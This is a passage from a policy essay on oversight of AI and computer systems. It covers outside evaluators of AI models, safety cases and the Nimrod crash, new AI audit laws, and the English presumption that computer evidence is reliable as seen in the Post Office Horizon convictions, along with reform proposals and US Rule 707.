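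Outside evaluators can make such assurances more credible. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to models, source code and training data. Apollo's terms, which Zvi reproduces, address some of the problems in the Post Office's reviews. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions, and will list the questions it could not assess.

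The arrangement still has gaps. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The evaluators will mainly look at whether models work against their developers, and none is due to measure how often a model misreports an interview.

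### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the benefit summaries, the main claim might be that using them causes no more wrong refusals than reading the transcripts. This could depend on three smaller claims: that tests found few serious omissions, that officials open the transcript before refusing, and that claimants can correct the summary. A critic can then attack the weakest of the three, probably the second in this example.

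Engineers have used safety cases for decades in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In the worst known failure of a safety case, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed the Nimrod's safety case the year before, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

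Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. BAE had left 40% of the hazards it identified "open" and 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ had not properly checked it. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. The Post Office's managers had held a similar belief about Horizon.

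AI developers have the same temptation, along with strong commercial reasons to finish quickly. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She recommended that they look for ways it could be unsafe.

However, the Nimrod safety case failed because the people who prepared it did the work badly, and a careful one would have given them a chance to find the fault. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases kept, but shorter, easier to understand and written by people close to the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to encourage the right attitude. Britain had made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, so that operators would have to think through their own hazards instead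 of ticking off a regulator's list.

That reasoning applies well to AI, which has no settled list of tests to pass. A good safety case sets out what else must be true for the system to be safe, which readers can't learn from a test score alone. It should also include the evidence against each claim, name an independent reviewer with the power to reject the case, and list the findings that would invalidate it. For example, if officials were found to be refusing claims without opening the transcript, the office would stop using the summaries until it had dealt with the problem.

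### What the new laws require

Lawmakers have begun to require logs and audits, but none of the four main measures would make anyone compare the woman's summary with her transcript.

| Measure | What it examines | Must a known defect be fixed? | Must it be disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system, including its accuracy in tests | Yes, if it puts the system in breach of the Act | To organisations using the system, and to regulators if serious |
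| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's processes for catastrophic risks | The auditor recommends improvements, with no separate duty to adopt them | Yes, for departures from the Act's rules and for the gravest incidents |
| California AB 1405 | Internal controls, processes and systems | The auditor suggests remedies, with no duty to adopt them | Only to the company that the auditor examined |
| White House accord | The company's controls and monitoring | The companies promise to fix "issues" | To a committee of the company's board |

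The EU AI Act comes closest to covering the example, though it would not bind a British benefits office. It classes as high-risk AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Such a system must automatically record events while it runs, and both its supplier and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not prescribe hash chains or signatures, and six months is short given that Robodebt letters questioned earnings from up to five years earlier. The organisation must also tell people when it uses such a system to help make decisions about them. A supplier might try to avoid these duties by arguing that a summary is only preparatory work, for which the Act allows an exemption. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties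 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, developers of the most powerful models must pay for an independent audit every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as unique among the American states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. But these processes are for catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines those as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so a thousand wrongly refused benefit claims would not count.

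Two provisions of the Illinois law would have been useful in the Horizon affair. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days and justify any redactions. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. This rule exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincere belief in an unchecked system might not be a sufficient defence.

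California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from January 2029 before carrying out the kinds of audit it covers. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors from assessing their own work and requires them to describe what they did not examine and any important gaps in their evidence. A report that followed these rules could not have presented only one side, as the Post Office's 2010 defence of Horizon did. However, the law does not itself require any company to have an audit, and a company that has one need not publish the report it receives.

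Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of independent directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test anything. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards to audit against. The accord could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments like these can gradually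 shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

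## What should a court require before it relies on computer output?

If a prosecution depends on a disputed computer output, the court should require the prosecutor to hand over the system's fault records and then show that this particular output is right. English prosecutors must already disclose anything that may help the defence, but courts presume that the computer was working until the defendant brings some evidence that it was not. Campaigners want Parliament to abolish that presumption, but ministers have so far left it in place. The two sides disagree about whether it caused the Horizon convictions.

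### Did the presumption cause the Horizon convictions?

The Ministry of Justice blames the Post Office miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Lawal and colleagues disagree in their reply to its 2025 consultation on computer evidence, writing that it was "precisely the presumption of reliability" that allowed the miscarriages. They think most of the prosecutions would have failed if the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable.

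Seema Misra's 2010 trial is a useful test of both arguments. If there had been no presumption, but the Post Office had disclosed no more than it did, the prosecution would have needed a witness to say that Horizon was working. It had one in Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who testified at her trial. A judge would almost certainly have accepted his word, since the House of Lords had once accepted a store detective's word about a till computer. The jury would probably still have convicted her.

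Suppose the presumption had applied, but the Post Office had disclosed everything it should have. Misra's lawyers would have had Fujitsu's fault records and the note about a bug that hid discrepancies from branches. That should have been enough to displace the presumption, and the prosecution would then have had to prove to the criminal standard that Horizon was working. Disclosure would have helped her more than a change in the burden of proof, which supports the Ministry's position.

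However, the duty of disclosure was already law, and the Post Office breached it for more than a decade before anyone outside could prove it. The presumption that computers work properly made this easier, because the Post Office could usually avoid asking its supplier how the system had failed. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system works must ask that question, and then holds the documents that the defence needs.

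The presumption may also have affected cases that never reached a jury. Josephine Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting when she could say only that she could not explain the losses. A defendant in that position has to consider what she could prove at trial. Court records do not show how many people pleaded guilty for this reason.

Some examples used against the presumption do not support abolishing it. In a House of Lords debate in February 2026, Lord Beamish, a longtime campaigner for sub-postmasters, described the Post Office's 1998 prosecution of a woman from Northumberland and blamed a presumption that the computer had to be right (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). But section 69, which made prosecutors prove that a computer was working, was still in force in 1998. He had also read court transcripts in which judges dismissed any suggestion of a computer error. If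 judges trusted computers that much, abolishing the presumption may not change their minds.

The Court of Appeal based its 2021 judgment on failures of investigation and disclosure. It also found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating every shortfall as a real loss unless the defendant could show otherwise. Withholding documents probably did more harm than the presumption that computers work correctly, but the presumption gave the Post Office less reason to look at those documents. Moving the burden of proof would have saved few of the sub-postmasters if courts had then accepted an engineer's assurance that the system was reliable.

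### What would it cost to abolish the presumption?

Ministers from both main parties have defended the presumption on practical grounds. In April 2024 the Conservative minister Viscount Camrose told peers that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. His Labour successor, Baroness Jones, gave nearly the same answer that December. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, quoted both answers in the February debate and, according to Hansard, asked how computer evidence could remain "above the law" if it was going to be so widespread.

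The cost depends mainly on when the prosecutor has to produce the proof. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 prosecutions a year rely on software and that an expert's report costs £2,000. A report in every case would cost £200 million. If defendants disputed the software in 2% of cases and only those needed a report, the cost would be £4 million. A £20 standard certificate in every case would cost £2 million, but courts would learn very little from it.

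The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting any reform to outputs that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud alert. The reform would exclude anything that a device merely captures or records, including emails, photographs, data extracted from phones and breathalyser readouts. This is reasonable for emails, but breathalyser readouts belong with the generated outputs. The Alcotest calculated its result from several readings, and a programming error could make it skip the lowest one.

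An item can also belong to both groups. Lawal and colleagues give the example of CCTV footage that police search with software. The footage is a recording, but if the software flags a firearm in it, the alert is the software's output and could be wrong even though the footage is genuine.

### Five proposals and three test cases

A good rule would have to work for very different outputs, such as these invented examples:

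- A speed camera records a car at 45 mph in a 30 mph zone. It has taken two photographs half a second apart, and markings on the road show that the car moved 10 metres between them. That is 20 metres a second, or about 45 mph.
- Horizon shows a shortfall of £20,000, and the sub-postmaster says that no money is missing.
- A language model summarises a suspect's recorded police interview and leaves out his explanation for a payment.

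The driver can check the camera's reading against the photographs, and the suspect can check the summary against the recording. The sub-postmaster has no such record to check, because the Post Office and Fujitsu hold the evidence that could confirm or disprove the shortfall.

**One option is to keep the presumption and enforce disclosure.** This would require the least change because the duty already exists. In the 2021 appeals, the Post Office accepted that it had to investigate whether Fujitsu's audit data was accurate whenever that data was essential to a prosecution. It also had to follow up reasonable lines of enquiry that the sub-postmaster raised. Lawal and colleagues want a formal rule requiring this, and want judges to exclude evidence or halt a case when a prosecutor withholds a known problem. Judges could do so only if somebody discovered that the problem had been withheld.

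In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69 through amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill. The amendment had two clauses, one reinstating the section and the other repealing the law that had abolished it. According to the explanatory statement in Hansard, prosecutors would have to give "a reasonable demonstration of the reliability" of their hardware and software. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported the amendment in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) as a safeguard against miscarriages of justice.

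Section 69 itself required less, because judges accepted thin evidence that a computer was "operating properly". The test is also badly suited to AI, because a language model that leaves out an important sentence is operating normally. The section applied to any computer-produced document, so the Ministry thinks it could now cover text messages and social media posts. Restoring it would therefore create work in many cases where nobody doubts the evidence, and might not protect a future defendant like Seema Misra. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the debate.

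**Admit evidence that is unchallenged or reliable.** In March 2026 Chakrabarti returned with amendment 21, which Hansard prints in full. It would have abolished the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence in any of three situations:

- nobody challenged it;
- the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it; or
- the court was "reasonably satisfied" that it was reliable.

Rules of court would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence and list what a judge should consider when assessing it. This version would have been much less burdensome than section 69, because most computer evidence goes unchallenged. It also covered whether the evidence was reliable, not just whether the machine was working. Lord Keen of Elie, speaking for the Conservatives, agreed that the need to remove the presumption was "now clear", according to Hansard.

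The amendment's weakness was its condition about reasonable challenges. Misra could not identify a fault in her terminal, so a judge in 2010 might have found her challenge unreasonable, which would have had the same effect as the presumption. Much would have depended on the rules of court, which nobody had yet written. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, after the minister promised to keep working on the problem.

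In 2020, Paul Marshall, James Christie and several colleagues proposed solving Misra's difficulty by having fault records disclosed in stages. The party relying on a system would begin by disclosing its known faults, the record of changes to it and any security audits, so the other side would not have to guess what to ask for. If these documents showed a well-managed system and no relevant fault, the court could rely on the output much as it does now. If they were missing or revealed a problem, that party would have to prove that the problem had not affected the disputed output.

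This should not be expensive, because well-run organisations already keep such records. It would also give badly run organisations a reason to start keeping them. But an error log contains only the faults that somebody noticed, and a defendant may need an expert to understand it. Lawal and colleagues suggest public funding for that expert, or a single independent expert for both sides.

**Requirements should differ by technology.** Lawal and colleagues would divide software into three tiers, based on how complex it is, how much human interpretation it needs and whether anyone regulates it.

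| Tier | Examples | What the prosecutor would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Complex AI | Facial recognition, generative AI, risk prediction | Training data sources, error rates for different demographic groups and peer-reviewed validation studies, with expert evidence |
| Semi-automated tools | Cameras that flag drivers using a phone, DNA mixture analysis | Proof that operators followed the manufacturer's procedures, after which a rebuttable presumption would apply |
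| Regulated devices with fixed rules | Breathalysers, body cameras | Proof of normal operation, such as a calibration certificate |

The tiers would direct most of the effort towards AI, but they have no obvious place for Horizon. Horizon added and subtracted according to fixed rules, which would put it near the bottom, but no regulator had approved it and nobody outside the Post Office and Fujitsu could check it. DNA mixture software is in the middle tier even though its outputs are probabilities, which are supposed to be a feature of the top tier.

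To keep costs down, Lawal and colleagues add that a short statement or certificate from the system's maintainer may often be enough, unless the defence raises "specific challenges". They would penalise anyone who gave a false assurance. But Jenkins signed statements of this kind, and Misra had no specific challenge to raise, so this concession could undo much of the reform.

Here is how each proposal would deal with the three test cases:

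| Proposal | Speed camera | Horizon shortfall | AI interview summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce disclosure | The driver sees the calibration records | Works only if the Post Office hands over Fujitsu's records | The defence gets the recording |
| Restore section 69 | The police certify that the camera worked | A Fujitsu witness would probably satisfy the judge | The summary passes if the software ran normally |
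| Amendment 21 | The court admits the reading unless the driver has a reasonable challenge | Depends on whether an unexplained loss counts as one | The suspect can challenge it by pointing to the recording |
| Staged disclosure | Test and repair records usually settle the matter | The defence sees the Known Error Log early | Fault records are unlikely to reveal this omission |
| Three tiers | A certificate, or a presumption that the driver can rebut | No clear tier | General error rates, which cannot show whether this summary is right |

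English law already has a special rule for speed cameras. Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a court can admit a camera's record only if the government has approved that type of device and the police have met the conditions of the approval. A driver can still dispute the result, as Peter Marrable did in 2020 when he used GPS data to rebut a camera reading of 72 mph in a temporary 50 mph zone. Lawal and colleagues would like similar approval for important software, but Horizon went through thousands of releases, and approval of one version would have been weak evidence about the next.

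The simplest way to check the interview summary is to play the recording. The court does not need to decide whether a language model is generally reliable when it can compare the summary with what the suspect said. A court should not accept a summary in place of its source if anybody disputes the summary.

None of these rules on admitting evidence would apply to the AI tools that the Home Office wants police to use to sort and summarise disclosure material. The prosecutor would not offer the software's choices as evidence, so the judge would have nothing to admit or exclude. Only the disclosure rules could require the police to test how much the software misses.

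Horizon needs the strictest rule of the three. Staged disclosure would give the sub-postmaster the fault records. The prosecutor should then have to show that the disputed figure was right, using the keystroke log, the paper slips or evidence of where the money went. To limit the cost, courts could require this only when the output is essential to the prosecution.

The Court of Appeal used a similar limit in 2021. It asked whether the reliability of Horizon's data was essential to each prosecution, and whether there was independent evidence of an actual loss. It upheld three of the 42 convictions because the data had not been essential in those cases. Some prosecutors would exaggerate their other evidence to avoid the stricter rule, so a judge should decide whether the rule applies, preferably before the defendant has to plead.

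### Where reform stands in England and Wales

The Ministry's consultation closed on 15 April 2025, and the Ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Ten months later, Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, told the Lords that anyone who took a problem to a competent lawyer would be horrified to wait nine months for an answer. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that the government had a lot of other legislation and that it was "a question of bandwidth". In March, Lord Keen was still asking what had happened to the consultation.

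Levitt has since looked for a solution in the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run. A committee of judges, lawyers and others writes them, so changing them does not require an Act of Parliament. According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot, another longstanding campaigner for sub-postmasters, left a meeting with the impression that she was "determined" to use them. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but said that using the rules would leave in place "the absurdity" of presuming that computer evidence is reliable.

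The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). Two days later the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee considered changes to the hearsay rules. Its *Minutes* (2026) describe the changes as promoting compliance with sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which cover business records and outputs that depend on information a person supplied. Members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They approved the changes, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates.

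The minutes do not give the wording, but the item's title includes the phrase "hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system". Horizon produced both, since a clerk's record of a sale was a person's statement and the time stamp on it came from the machine. The new rules would help defendants if they made prosecutors say which parts of a print-out a person had entered and which the computer had calculated. But neither section requires a test of the software itself, so better compliance with them would not have exposed Horizon's defects.

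Procedure rules probably can't go much further. When the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed expert witnesses on 12 June, it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because the common law governs that. The same reasoning suggests that the committee could not abolish a common law presumption. The committee thought that rules could still require experts to state who regulates them, if anyone, but it postponed a decision.

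The committee signed *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* that day without the hearsay changes. The rules dealt with other subjects, such as sentencing and support for witnesses, and left the presumption unchanged when most of them took effect on 5 October. The committee had scheduled further meetings for 24 July and 2 October.

Two questions from the March debate matter for judging the eventual rules. According to Hansard, Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could argue their case without proper access to the system. She called the government's approach a "quick fix" and wanted it followed by a more careful review of the presumption. Arbuthnot asked whether the rules for civil courts would change too. Lee Castleton lost his case in a civil court, so a change to criminal procedure would not have helped him.

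### Are France, Germany and India stricter?

Arbuthnot also told the Lords about a letter in which Levitt compared foreign laws. By his account in Hansard, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India requires a strict authentication process. He pointed out that criminal justice had not "ground to a halt" in those countries. This fairly answers ministers who predict severe delays, but the laws are less strict than his summary suggests.

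In France, Article 427 of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets prosecutors prove most offences by any kind of evidence, and judges decide whether it convinces them. Article 1366 of the Civil Code comes closer to requiring that a document be unaltered. It gives an electronic document the same weight as paper if its author can be identified and it was made and stored in a way that guarantees its integrity. A guarantee that the records were unaltered would not have exposed Horizon's false shortfalls.

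German judges are also generally free to decide how much weight to give evidence. Formal testing matters most for measuring devices such as speed cameras. Since a 1993 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, a trial court relying on a standard measuring procedure has normally needed to state only the method and the margin of error it allowed, unless there is a concrete sign of a mistake. This works much like the English presumption, but applies only to devices that have been officially tested. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court added that drivers are in principle entitled to see measurement data that is not in the court file. Together, testing, a presumption and access to data suit speed cameras well, but Germany does not test every company's accounting software in the same way.

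India has the closest equivalent to section 69. Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, its 2023 evidence law, requires a certificate for electronic records. One condition is that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault did not affect the record. The certificate must include the record's hash, and an expert must sign part of the certificate. This protects well against tampering after the hash was made. But the people signing only have to certify to the best of their knowledge and belief, so an engineer who sincerely trusted Horizon could have signed.

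India's experience also suggests that requiring certificates can create legal uncertainty. Its courts disagreed for years about when an earlier version of the requirement was compulsory, until the Supreme Court settled the main question in 2020.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American federal judges already have to check an expert's methods before a jury hears the evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

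- will help the jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- applies them reliably to the facts of the case.

If a party offers a program's output without an expert to explain it, Rule 702 "isn't obviously applicable", according to a paper in the agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025). A party could therefore avoid questions about the software's methods by not calling the witness who would have to answer them.

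Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a human witness, a court could have admitted it only if it met the four requirements above. The rule would have exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the committee recommended releasing the draft for public comment.

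The fourth requirement is the most useful, because it makes the party address the case before the court and not only the system's general record. This would have helped a defendant facing a facial-recognition match or a DNA likelihood ratio. It might not have helped a sub-postmaster, because adding up receipts takes no expertise, so a judge could have treated a Horizon shortfall as an ordinary business record. An AI summary of an interview might also have escaped the rule, because someone who listened to the interview can summarise it without being an expert.

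The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments from groups that are often on opposite sides. One comment was *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), from the American Association for Justice, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers. Another came from the Washington Legal Foundation, which generally favours business. It objected that the term "machine-generated evidence" was vague and, taken literally, would include any computer print-out (WLF, 2026). Other critics thought the rule premature, or expected it to cause long side disputes about software.

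Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested replacing the disputed term with "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her term would cover a program's finding that two faces match but not an ordinary email. Some critics feared that Rule 707 would encourage parties to use AI evidence without calling an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". This is a strong answer because the rule would have added a check where there may be none.

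It was harder to decide whether requirements written for people make sense for software. One submission to a January 2026 hearing, published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, argued that judges should not have to adapt language about human expertise to models and algorithms, and asked the committee to write separate standards for machines. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, had worried about a "confusing system" in which a judge assessed the software under one rule and the expert explaining it under another.

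The committee met again on 7 May 2026 and, in its report that month, recommended final approval of changes to Rule 609, which it had published for comment alongside Rule 707. But it paused Rule 707 and planned a conference with technical experts and practising lawyers for 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026).

Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* explains that the conference was to consider whether the rule was necessary and to look at a second draft, Rule 901(c), which deals with deepfakes. Anyone who claims that an item of evidence is an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support that claim. The other party would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. This draft resembles the English presumption and could cause the same difficulty,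 because a defendant may need the original file or the device it came from to show that something is wrong. Without a new rule, American judges have to decide case by case when to admit a program's conclusions.
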